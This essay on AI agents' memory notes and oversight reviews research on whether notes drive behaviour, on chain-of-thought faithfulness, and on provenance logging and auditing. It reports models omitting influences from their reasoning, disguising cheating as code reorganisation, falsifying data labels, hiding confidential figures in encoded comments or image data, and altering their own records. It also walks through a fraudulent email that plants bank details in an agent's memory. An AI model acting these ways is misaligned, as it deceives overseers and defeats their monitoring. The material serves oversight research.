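Agents don't always use a fact they have, even when the task requires it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents retrieved text containing the correct, up-to-date value in 55 test runs but acted on that value in only 30 of them. In some tasks that required several facts, even agents with a clean, full transcript ignored up to half of the facts they had.

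Agents can also depend too much on what they have stored. *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026) describes a made-up problem in which a model has to say whether eating citrus increases the chance of scurvy. The model's memory contained an earlier version of the problem with the answer "Yes". In the new version, the probability of scurvy is 0.38 with citrus and 0.41 without it, so the correct answer is no. The model still answered yes, relying on the stored answer instead of the new probabilities.

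Other studies also disagree on whether agents make more use of raw records or condensed notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gave agents a series of puzzles and let them choose whether to keep, delete or summarise past attempts. They kept the originals by default and did better than agents that had to summarise. But *REM* (2026) found that coding agents mentioned about a quarter of the identifiers (such as names of functions) in a raw record and half of those in a prose summary. An agent can mention a name without depending on it, and a quarter of the identifiers in a long record may be more than half of those in a short summary. In the same study, simply adding the right past experience to the agent's context didn't raise the success rate.

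These results suggest that a condensed note is most likely to affect an agent's behaviour when it states something specific that the agent needs and can't find elsewhere. "Acme: net 45, not 30" is an example, if the payment terms appear nowhere else. "Always check customer details carefully" is less likely to have an effect because it contains no specific information.

### The notes that people can read may matter least

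This is a problem for anyone who hopes to oversee agents by reading their notes. The condensed notes are the only part of a busy agent's memory that a person can keep up with, but in systems like those that Zhao and colleagues tested, they are also the part that affects success least. A supervisor could read sensible lessons every day while the agent copies its actions from old records that nobody has read.

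Nobody could keep up with all the old records, but a reviewer might not need to. ExpeL gives the agent at most six past records for a factual question and two for a household task. If the program logged which records it loaded, the reviewer could read just those. But she would have to do this for every task she wanted to check, and records that look harmless on their own might still be bad examples in a new situation.

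A reassuring note that has no effect is particularly dangerous. Suppose the invoicing agent's memory contains the line "Never send an invoice without approval". A bookkeeper who sees it may stop checking. If the agent still seeks approval in every run after someone deletes the line, something else is causing that behaviour, perhaps the instruction file or the model's training, and the behaviour could change if the firm changes either one. If the agent skips approval whether or not the line is there, the bookkeeper has been relying on an instruction the agent doesn't follow.

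It can also be good for an agent's behaviour to depend only weakly on its notes. An agent that still asks for approval after a tester changes the line to "Always send invoices without approval" is safer than one that obeys. The purpose of an editing test is to find out which sentences the overseer can use to predict what the agent will do, not to show that every note has a large effect.

Companies could give notes more influence over agents' behaviour by training agents to use them, as Luo and colleagues did. But if the training rewards only success at the task, it also allows the language drift that Sullivan and Koller describe. The notes might then become both more influential and harder for people to interpret, so a company that trains its agents this way should test again afterwards whether the notes mean the same thing to people and agents.

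### Changing the situation instead of the note

An editing test shows what a note does only in the situations the tester chose. The note might be harmless in those but cause trouble in another. To check for this, the tester can keep the memory the same and change the task.

Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, edit stored text to detect what they call false memory. They use the term for a lesson that worked in the agent's past tasks but misleads it in a new one, not for an inaccurate record. In one example, an agent had learned from past problems to associate the word "younger" with addition, so it added when a new problem containing the word required subtraction.

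The researchers built small memories of six examples each. In one test, every positive film review had the tag "[!]". They then added the tag to negative reviews to see whether the model would follow the tag or the text. In another test, they removed the tag from positive reviews. They also tried switching from film reviews to tweets, and using a version-numbering scheme in which higher numbers meant older software.

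Their method, FAME, uses the model's activations to look for false memory before the model answers. It compares the activations for the changed question with those for ordinary questions about the same memory, and checks whether the difference points towards the wrong answer. They score the method by how often it ranks a randomly chosen case of false memory above a randomly chosen case without one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. FAME scored between 76.2 and 96.7 per cent in the controlled tests, which used a small Llama model, and between 71.6 and 86.1 per cent on more realistic mathematics, programming and reasoning problems.

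The model was often about as confident in answers caused by false memory as in correct ones, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. An overseer who already knew the right answer could see the mistake, but she often won't know it. FAME also requires access to the model's activations and a supply of suitably changed questions. Customers of most AI companies can edit their agents' notes but can't see the activations, so they would have to rely on the answers.

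The invoicing firm could try the simpler half of this method by keeping the note about Acme and giving the agent an order from Acme Ireland, a separate company with 30-day terms. If the invoice gives 45 days, the note is affecting a customer it wasn't meant for. Deleting the note and rerunning Acme's own invoice would not reveal this.

### What an edit can miss

An edit can show no effect because two sources contain the same information. Suppose that Acme's terms are in both the agent's note and the customer record in the accounting software:

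| Agent's note | Customer record | Terms on the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 45 days |
| Deleted | Present | 45 days |
| Present | Deleted | 45 days |
| Deleted | Deleted | 30 days |

Anyone who tested the two separately would conclude that neither mattered. If the firm then removed both as clutter, Acme's next invoice would be wrong. Other notes have an effect only together. For example, "Skip step 4 for the usual ones" may do nothing until the agent also has a list of the usual ones.

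To catch these interactions, the tester has to change each item alone and both together, as in the table. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) uses a similar design to trace how a mistake spreads through a conversation. The mistake can spread by entering the agent's memory or by influencing the user's next question. The researchers independently vary whether each route carries the correct or the mistaken answer, which produces four versions of the conversation to compare.

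Deleting notes in pairs quickly becomes impractical for a whole memory file. A file of 100 notes contains 4,950 pairs, so testing each pair with 20 runs would take 99,000 runs. Larger groups can matter too, and just 20 notes form more than a million combinations. Srivastava tests notes one at a time because nobody could test every combination. A practical compromise is to blank the whole file, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on, continuing wherever the behaviour changes. This would show that Acme's note matters if both copies of the terms were in the same file, but it could miss a copy stored elsewhere.

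Retrieval also complicates these tests. According to *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), whether an agent keeps repeating an old mistake depends jointly on which records it retrieves, what guidance it draws from them and what it then stores. If a tester deletes one record, the search may return a different one in its place, and the tester would then be measuring the effect of swapping records rather than removing one.

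Some edits are also too strange to reveal much about normal behaviour. Zhao and colleagues' corrupted notes contained tags such as "[CORRUPTED_561]". A model might recognise the damage and disregard the note, even though it would have followed a plausible but mistaken one. The corruption also left much of the advice readable. One damaged lesson still included the advice to look up "the exact name or [CORRUPTED_842]" to avoid confusing people with similar names. An agent could follow this almost as well as before, so an unchanged success rate is weak evidence that it had ignored the lesson.

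The best edits look like something the agent could have written. For the invoicing agent, that means a different number of days, another customer's name or an older version of the same note. Even these edits may conflict with other information the agent has. If a contract in its files specifies 45 days, the agent may see "net 60", sensibly check the contract and use 45. The test would then understate how much the agent relies on the note when nothing contradicts it.

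Editing the notes can only reveal causes that are written in them. If the agent skips approval because of a habit that isn't in its notes, a tester could edit every line without finding the cause.

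## What the notes leave out or misstate

A note affects what an agent does only when a model reads it, and the model's response also depends on its weights. Reading a whole memory file therefore shows only part of what drives the agent. The file may leave out what matters most, and some of it may be wrong.

### One memory, two models

Suppose the invoicing agent decides whether to charge customers a late fee. The firm's instructions leave this to the agent's judgement, and the agent's memory file lists who has paid late before. The agent tends to waive the fee for companies with famous names because of something in its training. Nothing in the memory file reveals this preference, and the agent doesn't need to write it down because the same weights produce it in every session. If the firm kept the file but switched to another company's model, the waivers might stop or go to different customers.

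Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how much two models get out of the same notes. They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, condense 48 invented histories into notes. Each model then answered 160 questions about each history, using its own notes and then the other model's:

| Who wrote the notes | Llama's correct answers | Qwen's correct answers |
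|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Changing the reader moved the score by at most 3.7 percentage points, while changing the writer moved it by 10 to 13. So when looking up facts, the two models got much the same information from the same notes, which supports the optimistic view of text memory. But *Memory Tax* (2026) found that, for many memory systems, changing the model that answered questions from a fixed memory affected scores more than it did for a simple system that searches the raw history. Neither result shows what two models would do when the notes leave them a choice, as they do with late fees.

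Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, came closer to testing conduct. Their agents worked through linked tasks, such as buying a series of compatible products within a budget. Partway through, the researchers switched models and gave the new one the full history. In the shopping tasks, a small Qwen model did about 35 points better with a larger Qwen model's history than with its own. But the larger model had been almost 50 points ahead, so with the same history the small model was still about 15 points behind.

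The history also strongly affected how the agents worked. The small model normally typed short product searches, but it wrote more detailed ones after inheriting the larger model's history. When the larger model took over from the small one, it mentioned the budget and checked its work almost as rarely as its predecessor had. The models seem to have picked up these habits from examples, so a raw record can pass on a bad habit even if no sentence in it recommends one.

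Summarising the history made the models copy less, which helped in some ways and hurt in others. When the small model took over from the larger one, its average success rate across three kinds of task was 28.6 per cent with the full history and 14.7 per cent with a summary. The summary left out much of what had made the agent succeed, but Choi and colleagues can't tell how much of the loss came from missing facts and how much from missing examples.

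### Working notes and explanations

How far an overseer can trust a note depends partly on what the agent uses it for. If a working note such as "Invoices 1 to 340 sent" is wrong, the agent will bill some customers twice or miss others, and someone will probably complain. But if the agent explains a decision by writing "Waived Birch's late fee because it usually pays on time", and the real reason was Birch's famous name, nothing goes wrong later to reveal this, because the fee has already been waived.

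A stored explanation can later guide what the agent does. Next month, a new instance of the agent may read the line about Birch and start waiving fees for everyone who usually pays on time. If the firm then edited the line and reran the agent, it would find that the line affects behaviour, but it still wouldn't know why the agent first waived Birch's fee.

A similar distinction applies to a model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that Emmons and colleagues (2025) separated tasks a model can do only by reasoning in writing from tasks it can do without written reasoning. If the model doesn't need the text, the reasoning may only rationalise an answer the model has already reached. If it does need the text, Emmons and colleagues argued, a monitor can see what the model is doing. In their experiments,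 monitors caught nearly everything when the reasoning was necessary.

Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as an explanation of how it reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to make models interpretable.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

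Most studies of whether a chain of thought is "faithful" measure completeness, by checking whether the text mentions something that influenced the answer. In an early example from 2023, Turpin and colleagues compared similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, according to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a blog post that criticises how people use this research. The feature changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention it in their reasoning.

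Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen answer A. According to *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, the models switched to the hinted answer significantly more often than to other answers, but often didn't mention the hint. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 4 uses such hints much less, which makes the test less informative for that model.

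Models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. By the paper's measure, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered 16.3 per cent of such pairs unfaithfully, ChatGPT-4o 7 per cent and DeepSeek R1 5.3 per cent.

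Notes can leave things out without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that hint tests treat every omission as unfaithful, which assumes that a model could write out its whole computation as a series of steps. An overseer only needs the notes to include enough for her to notice the behaviour she is worried about.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested whether reasoning contains that much. The researchers chose mathematics questions that the models couldn't solve or easily guess, then supplied clues to the answers, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer directly, while others took work to decipher.

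When a clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, the models almost always wrote out their steps. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. With easy clues, the models often didn't mention using them. Even so, another model that read the reasoning without seeing the clues detected their use in 99.3 per cent of runs. It wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of runs without a clue.

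METR's standard for showing the work doesn't require an honest account of where an idea came from. In one of its invented illustrations, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw the multiplication in a dream, then correctly works out the answer. The explanation is false, but a monitor could still follow the calculation. The experiments used an unusual prompt that made models use the clues reliably, so they don't show how often models would use them without it.

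Bürger and colleagues found that even necessary reasoning can hide an important influence. They asked several models to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient. To make sure that the written reasoning was necessary, they looked at cases where the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right diagnosis without it. They then removed one fact, such as the patient's sex, and reran the model many times. From the change in how often it was right, they estimated the smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced:

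```
minimum share = (rate with fact − rate without fact) / rate with fact
```

The invoicing firm could test its late fees in the same way. Suppose the agent waives 60 of 100 fees for a famous company, but only 45 of 100 when the firm changes the name to an unfamiliar one. The name then influenced at least (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60 = 0.25, or a quarter, of the famous company's waivers. This assumes the agent would waive no more than 45 of the fees for other reasons. If the agent mentions the company's fame in fewer than a quarter of these waivers, its stated reasons are incomplete. The firm still can't tell which waivers the name decided.

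For a small Qwen model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct diagnoses, and a field about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24 per cent. The model's reasoning almost never used either fact. Models often copied out all the patient's details before reasoning, so a simple search for the word "female" could have falsely suggested that the text was complete.

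Bürger and colleagues also checked whether the model might be applying the missing fact only after it had finished reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact and inserted the fact just as the model settled on its answer. This produced only about 7 per cent of the usual effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine field, so the facts had acted mostly by changing the reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that hidden information can do this by tipping a model towards one of several plausible steps, which leaves no obvious gap in the argument.

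These were harmless tasks, and the largest model had 31 billion weights. But OpenAI has reported a similar pattern in a leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to the model writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length.

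The difference remained in a test of whether a patient's opinion swayed the model's answers to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. In a coding test, Astra often described a way of cheating as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described it as getting round a restriction. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not intend the drop in how often Astra writes out its reasoning.

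A model whose reasoning reveals less does not necessarily behave worse. OpenAI found that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. A monitor that saw only Astra's actions and outputs also did better than one that saw only Sol's, though OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to flaws in the tests.

### Which findings apply to stored notes

These studies examined reasoning about a single task, so they don't measure how complete memory files are. Their evidence of omissions probably applies to memory files too, because an agent usually writes its notes by condensing a transcript of its work. If the transcript never mentions Birch's fame as a reason for the waiver, the note is unlikely to either.

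METR's high detection rate is weaker evidence about notes because its monitor could read a model's whole attempt at a problem, whereas an overseer reading notes may have only one line about a week's work. Astra's results also suggest, by analogy, that a monitor can detect less when an agent writes less.

In one respect, agents depend more on notes than on a chain of thought. While a model is reasoning, it can use the internal results of its earlier steps as well as the words it has written. A new instance doesn't have those internal results, so it needs a record to know, for example, that invoice 340 was the last one sent. But a bias toward famous companies can affect its choices without being recorded in the notes.

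### Mistakes without deceit

An agent may fail to write down everything it needs, even when it tries to. Goyal and Ray found that about 80 per cent of the accuracy lost by using notes was lost when a model wrote them. In a preliminary test, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 per cent of the evidence needed for the questions, while Llama's kept 64.5 per cent despite being slightly longer. When Goyal and Ray had models rewrite the notes without access to the original history, performance never recovered to 90 per cent of what the new model achieved with its own notes.

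A summary can also state a rule that nobody made. Suppose the bookkeeper lets Birch pay late once because a parcel got lost. The agent writes "Birch: late payment fine". A later summary combines this with a similar note about another customer and produces "Late payment fine for regular customers". Each step makes the text shorter and more general, until it records a policy the firm never adopted.

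Other notes are true when the agent writes them but become false later. If Acme renegotiates its terms to 30 days, the line "Acme: net 45, not 30" will be wrong. Checking it against the original conversation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent recorded that conversation correctly.

Agents can also give a misleading impression of how their memory works. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a companion chatbot they had built and tested with nine colleagues for about a month. Lita stored facts from conversations, observations about each user's habits, and a first-person account of how it was changing. The program was supposed to combine repeated observations and assign them higher confidence.

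It never did so for the users' habits or for Lita's account of itself. The program looked for similar entries by splitting them into words at spaces. Lita's entries were in Japanese, which doesn't normally put spaces between words, so the program found no matches. When the store of observations filled up, the program discarded the oldest. By the end, it had lost 73.6 per cent of its 402 observations about users. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the person who talked to Lita most and 10 of 15 about the person who talked to Lita least.

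The participants recognized some limits of Lita's claims about itself. Only one of the nine agreed that Lita was changing and growing through its conversations. That claim overstated what was in the notes. Claude had drafted it as a summary of many notes about small changes, and one of the researchers had revised it.

They were less able to judge Lita's memory. On average, they rated Lita's understanding of their interests at the midpoint of the scale, although the program had thrown away most of what it had observed. The list of current memories they could request didn't show what was missing, so only someone with the logs and the code could have found the fault. However, Ikeda and Ishikawa could not link individual ratings to the logs, and Lita may have gained some understanding from the observations that survived.

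### Records that mislead

Some agents have written false records when they could have written true ones. The system card describes tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. In some follow-up conversations, however, it repeated its earlier false claims to a person or failed to correct them. Astra often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo doesn't regard its low rates as strong evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

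A document can also hide information outside its ordinary text. In another test, Astra and Sol hid confidential figures in a written report. Astra usually put them in encoded comments that were easy to notice, while Sol used places such as captions and image data. Agents can alter their own records too, as some did in the Hugging Face attack.

These cases limit how far an overseer can rely on agents' need for accurate working notes. An agent needs a record to be accurate only if it will rely on that record later, which may not be true of a dataset for other people or a log for a supervisor. A false note can also mislead the agent's next instance. If one session falsely records that the bookkeeper approved a bill, the next may send the bill in good faith, and its reasoning will show nothing suspicious.

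### Whether long tasks force information into text

Defenders of text memory can reply that serious misbehaviour usually takes planning and that, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue, a long-term plan would have to go into the agent's memory. METR's results support this for reasoning within a task. The agents that Luo and colleagues trained also did much worse when the researchers blanked their notes. The blog post on nudged reasoning argues that hidden influences may produce some harmful behaviour but are too limited to support complex scheming.

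*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* provides some further support. It finds that following a complicated cue takes reasoning that a monitor can usually see. But the models may have ignored complicated cues because they couldn't decipher them, and a more capable model could. The post also warns that a model might follow such cues only rarely but be hard to catch when it does.

More capable models can also do more without writing anything, as Astra does. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of tasks models can handle without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Models may therefore no longer need to write out their reasoning for tasks that once required it.

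However capable it is, a new instance of an agent can't remember last month's events, so the reply is stronger for facts that the agent must carry between sessions. But the agent can also recover much of this information from emails, accounts or half-finished work, and someone who reads only its memory file will miss what the agent finds elsewhere.

Suppose the invoicing agent overcharges customers by varying amounts and has to keep the totals consistent from month to month. It must be able to find out what it charged each customer and what the correct amount was, so some record of the scheme has to survive, though it may be in the accounts rather than the notes. The agent needs no such record to favour famous companies, because it can decide each late fee separately. Even if the firm read a complete and accurate memory file every month, it could find the preference only by comparing what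 different customers paid.

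## Recording who wrote a memory and how it was used

A person who opens an agent's memory file sees only its latest version. The computer records when a program last saved the file, but not which line changed or who changed it. If the agent deleted a warning last week, the file won't show that the warning was ever there. It also won't show which lines the agent had loaded when it sent a payment. An overseer therefore needs separate records to judge whether a note is authentic.

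### From an email to a payment

Suppose that the invoicing agent also pays refunds, and that its memory file has gained a fifth line:

```
Acme: refunds to account ending 4471
```

The table follows this line from its source to a payment.

| Stage | What the text contains | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Email, 3 March | "We have changed banks. Please send refunds to the account ending 4471." | Nothing yet. The email shows the time and an address that Acme has never used before |
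| Compaction summary | "Acme has changed banks. Refunds go to 4471." | The sender |
| Memory file | "Acme: refunds to account ending 4471" | The date, and the fact that the account is new |
| Refund, 10 June | $2,400 to the account ending 4471 | Any link to the line that supplied the account number |

The model drops the origin of the bank details when it writes the summary. Until then, anyone could see that they came from an unfamiliar address, but the summary states the sender's claim as a fact about Acme. The email may still be in the inbox, but the memory file doesn't refer to it.

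When the bookkeeper reads the file in April, she sees five lines, all in the agent's usual style, even though their contents came from different sources. She supplied the payment terms herself, the agent worked out the export limit, and a stranger supplied the bank account. The agent did write the fifth line, so it isn't a forgery, but it appears to record something that Acme may never have said.

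The firm could test how well it would cope by picking 20 lines at random and trying to trace each to a source and a date. It could also have a colleague change one line without warning, then see whether anyone can find the change and identify who made it. Version-control software, which keeps every saved version of a file, would help with the second test but not the first.

### What to record

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey research on agents that keep information between sessions. They model a stored memory as a record with eight parts, of which the text is only one. The others include its source, its time, what permits it to influence an action, where the agent may use it, and which decisions it has affected. Most memory systems, they find, explicitly represent only the text. A fuller record of the Acme line might look like this:

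```
Text:         Acme: refunds to account ending 4471
Source:       email, 3 March, 14:07, unknown sender
Written by:   invoicing agent, session 212
Confirmed by: nobody
Replaces:     Acme: refunds to account ending 0938
```

A bookkeeper who saw this would know to telephone Acme. To keep such records and make use of them, the firm would take five steps:

1. **Attach a source and time to each entry.** The program should fill these in where it can, because the model may misremember where it read something. When the agent merges several notes, the new note should list all their sources.
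2. **Add to the history without overwriting it.** A correction becomes a new entry that names the one it replaces, so the old account number stays on file.
3. **Log every retrieval.** The log should include what the agent searched for and which entries came back.
4. **Link each action to the entries the agent had loaded.** If the firm learns that the email was a fraud, it can then list every refund that might have relied on it.
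5. **Keep these records where the agent can't change them.** The agent can ask for a new entry, but a separate program writes it. Some of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack altered their own records, so the risk is real.

The links in step 4 show that a note was available to the agent, but only an editing test can show that the note affected what the agent did.

How far the firm can trust the history depends on how well it is protected. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. In an append-only log, nobody can delete or reorder entries. In a hash chain, a program also computes a short fingerprint of each entry from its text and the previous fingerprint:

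```
fingerprint 1 = H(entry 1)
fingerprint 2 = H(entry 2, fingerprint 1)
fingerprint 3 = H(entry 3, fingerprint 2)
```

If someone changes entry 1, none of the three stored fingerprints will match. A person who controlled the whole log could recompute them all, so the strongest level adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The agent must not have access to the key.

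The firm also has to decide in advance which details to record. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log omits a detail on which a rule depends, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule. Suppose the firm forbids payments to a new account until someone has confirmed the account by telephone. If the log has no place for confirmations, it won't show whether the agent broke the rule, no matter how many refunds it lists.

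### How little research covers auditing

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works, nearly all from 2023 to 2026, by the stages of a memory's life cycle they address. One work could count towards several stages.

| Stage | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving memories | 269 | 62% |
| Writing them | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing how the agent used them | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting them | 66 | 15% |
| Undoing their effects | 27 | 6% |

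A review of 435 works describes auditing as sparse and "shallow where it exists". Its most concrete example is a 2023 interface that lets a user edit a memory and watch how the agent's behaviour changes. According to the review, auditing depends on sources and links that a system must save as it runs. Without these, an auditor can inspect the current memory but can't reconstruct what lay behind a past action. None of the works reports how well a system recovers after its memory is corrupted, or what the recovery costs.

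Ding and colleagues call their counts estimates. Most of their searches deliberately targeted neglected subjects such as permissions, deletion and undoing, so the counts probably overstate how much attention these subjects receive. The share of works that cover forgetting, auditing or undoing rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 46 per cent in 2026.

### A log of what the agent looked up

Lacasse, Hatier and Baker (2026), in *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)*, describe a memory that logs every retrieval. MOSS keeps conversations in unaltered text files. A database holds a summary of each passage, with its time, the people it mentions and other labels. MOSS answers a question in four steps:

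1. The model works out what kind of question it is and specifies what to look for.
2. A program translates the request into SQL, the standard language for searching databases.
3. The database runs the search without using a language model, and the system logs it.
4. The model reads the results and either searches again or answers.

Anyone can rerun a logged search on the same version of the database and get the same results. With such a log, the invoicing firm could see that the agent had looked up the fifth line shortly before paying the refund.

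The evidence for MOSS comes from one scholar, who used it daily for about a year with some 44 million tokens of conversation. MOSS kept working through several changes of model and storage. Lacasse and colleagues say the logs made it possible to trace each wrong answer to a bad search or a gap in the index. They have not yet run a benchmark or a controlled comparison with other systems, and they leave defences against planted memories for later.

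They also go too far in claiming that the logs can always explain why an agent gave an answer. The logs record what the model searched for and read, but not how it used what it read. The model also writes its own searches, so the same question can lead to different searches on different days.

### A log of what the agent did

Nian and colleagues point to Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, to show that protected records are practical. Before the agent sends a payment or deletes a file, Aegis checks the request against a set of rules. It allows the request, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and saves a signed, hash-chained record. In a test of 1,000 requests, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per request, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and raised false alarms on 1.2 per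 cent of 500 harmless requests.

A tamper-evident log of actions therefore adds little overhead, but it records only part of what the firm needs. For the Acme refund, Aegis would record the amount, the account number and the time, but not the memory the account number came from. The firm would have to combine this log with a record of which memories the agent retrieved. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis also doesn't capture the full chain of people and agents behind a request.

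Their other evidence is a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which found 617 security problems, most of them tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Such weaknesses make trustworthy records less likely, but the scan didn't measure the records themselves.

Nian and colleagues also describe a way to identify authors when the logs are missing. Each agent's choice of words carries a hidden statistical pattern, which an auditor with the right key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, its attribution score was 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, compared with at most 4.2 per cent for rival methods. The method could help show which agent wrote a note, but it wouldn't show that the agent took the account number from a stranger's email.

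### Labels for how the agent used each memory

In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to connect coding agents' memories with their actions. Of the 12 software developers they interviewed, 11 said they couldn't tell whether an agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular memory. Seven had resorted to asking the agent what it remembered.

The system they built, MemoSync, asks the developer to approve changes to the memory and shows which memories the agent plans to use. The agent cites them by number as it works. Afterwards, an audit gives each one a label:

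| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Violated | The agent's work went against the memory |
| Shaped | The memory influenced the agent's work |
| Not applicable | The task gave no occasion to use it |
| No visible effect | The audit saw no sign that it mattered |

MemoSync also records whether a label is based on the agent's own citations or on the audit. In the audit, the same agent reads the whole exchange in a separate branch of the conversation. In one example, a rule requires prices in whole cents, but the agent enters 12.5 for an order of $12.50. The audit labels the rule "violated" and points to the number.

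Zhang and colleagues had 132 people build two web applications with a coding agent. A third of them used MemoSync, a third had an automatic memory that they could view as a summary, and a third had a text file that they could read and edit.

| Average result | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Text file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the finished software | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Accuracy about what the agent remembered | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
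| Error in judging how far the agent applied a memory (0 to 4) | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Times they checked the memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |

The people with the text file could read all of the agent's memory, yet they were the least accurate about what it contained. The accuracy measure has a weakness, though, because every memory in the questionnaire was in the store. Someone who assumed that the agent remembered everything would have scored 100 per cent.

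The study compared whole systems, so it can't show how much the labels contributed. It also doesn't establish that the labels were right. Zhang and colleagues report that a model agreed with human annotators on 97.5 per cent of a sample, but that model was judging the finished software, not producing the labels. The word "shaped" also implies more certainty than the audit supports, because the audit covers what happened and doesn't include rerunning the task without the memory. An auditor that uses the same model as the agent may also miss the same things the agent misses.

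### What a history costs

Storage is the smallest expense. A busy agent might produce 5 million tokens of raw records a day. At about four characters a token, that is 20 megabytes, or about 7 gigabytes a year. Screenshots would take up far more space.

A permanent history makes privacy harder to protect, because it also preserves what people have asked the firm to delete. Ding and colleagues argue that a deletion should reach every summary, vector and other copy made from the original, but that existing methods tend to change only one. The firm could keep the text in a separate store and put only fingerprints in the permanent log. After a deletion, an auditor could then see that an entry had existed but not what it contained. Until the text is deleted, a full record of the firm's emails and payments would still be valuable to a thief.

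Checking the records takes people's time, which is a bigger burden than the milliseconds Aegis adds. MemoSync's users made about 25 changes or approvals each, on top of their 70 checks. They didn't report a heavier workload, and the researchers found no significant difference in how long the tasks took. But when nine developers used the system on their own projects for a week, some wanted fewer requests for confirmation. One of them also said the audit caught a lapse that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

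### Genuine records of false claims

If the thief had broken into Acme's real email account, the message would come from the right address, the history would be unbroken and every signature would be valid. The refund would link to the note, and the note to the email. All these records would be accurate, but the money would still go to the thief. An audit like MemoSync's would probably label the note "shaped", because the agent followed it.

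An agent can also give a misleading account of its own reasons, and a signed log won't reveal this. The log can prove when the agent wrote its reason for waiving Birch's late fee, but not that the reason was the real one.

To catch the thief, someone has to check the claim against a source that the thief doesn't control, for example by calling Acme on a number the firm already had. If nobody does, the bookkeeper can still use the history when Acme asks where its refund is, to find the email, the note and every other payment that went to the same account.

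## Whether readable but doubtful records are better than admitted opacity

The firm with the invoicing agent can read the agent's notes but has several reasons to doubt them. It could keep reading them and allow for the doubts. Or it could adopt admitted opacity, which means accepting that it doesn't know what drives the agent and relying only on limits to what the agent can do and checks on what it has done.

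### The two arguments

The argument for reading doubtful records goes like this:

1. Faulty agents leave incriminating notes more often than sound agents do.
2. The reader knows roughly how much more often.
3. She is free to ignore the notes, so she will change her plans only when they make another plan look better.
4. So she can't expect to do worse by reading them.

The argument for admitted opacity is mostly about the reader:

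1. Notes can omit or misstate what drives an agent.
2. People overrate plausible text, so they treat a clean file as better evidence than it is.
3. Once reassured, they drop other safeguards.
4. This can do more harm than reading the notes prevents.
5. So some firms would be safer treating their agents as sealed boxes.

Both sides accept that the notes are imperfect. They disagree about whether people know how imperfect, and whether they act accordingly.

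The statistician David Blackwell gave the argument for reading a mathematical basis in the early 1950s. He asked when one source of information is at least as useful as another to everybody, whatever decision they face. He proved that this is true exactly when someone could produce the second source from the first by adding noise, without learning anything more about the facts. Anyone can turn a memory file into a blank page by ignoring what it contains, so the file must be at least as useful as a blank page. (For the same reason, a summary made only from a raw record can't be more useful than the record to a reader with unlimited time.)

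The result assumes that the reader knows how reliable the file is and that reading it takes no time or effort. Applied to an agent, it also assumes that the agent writes the same notes whether or not anyone reads them. An overseer can't count on any of these assumptions.

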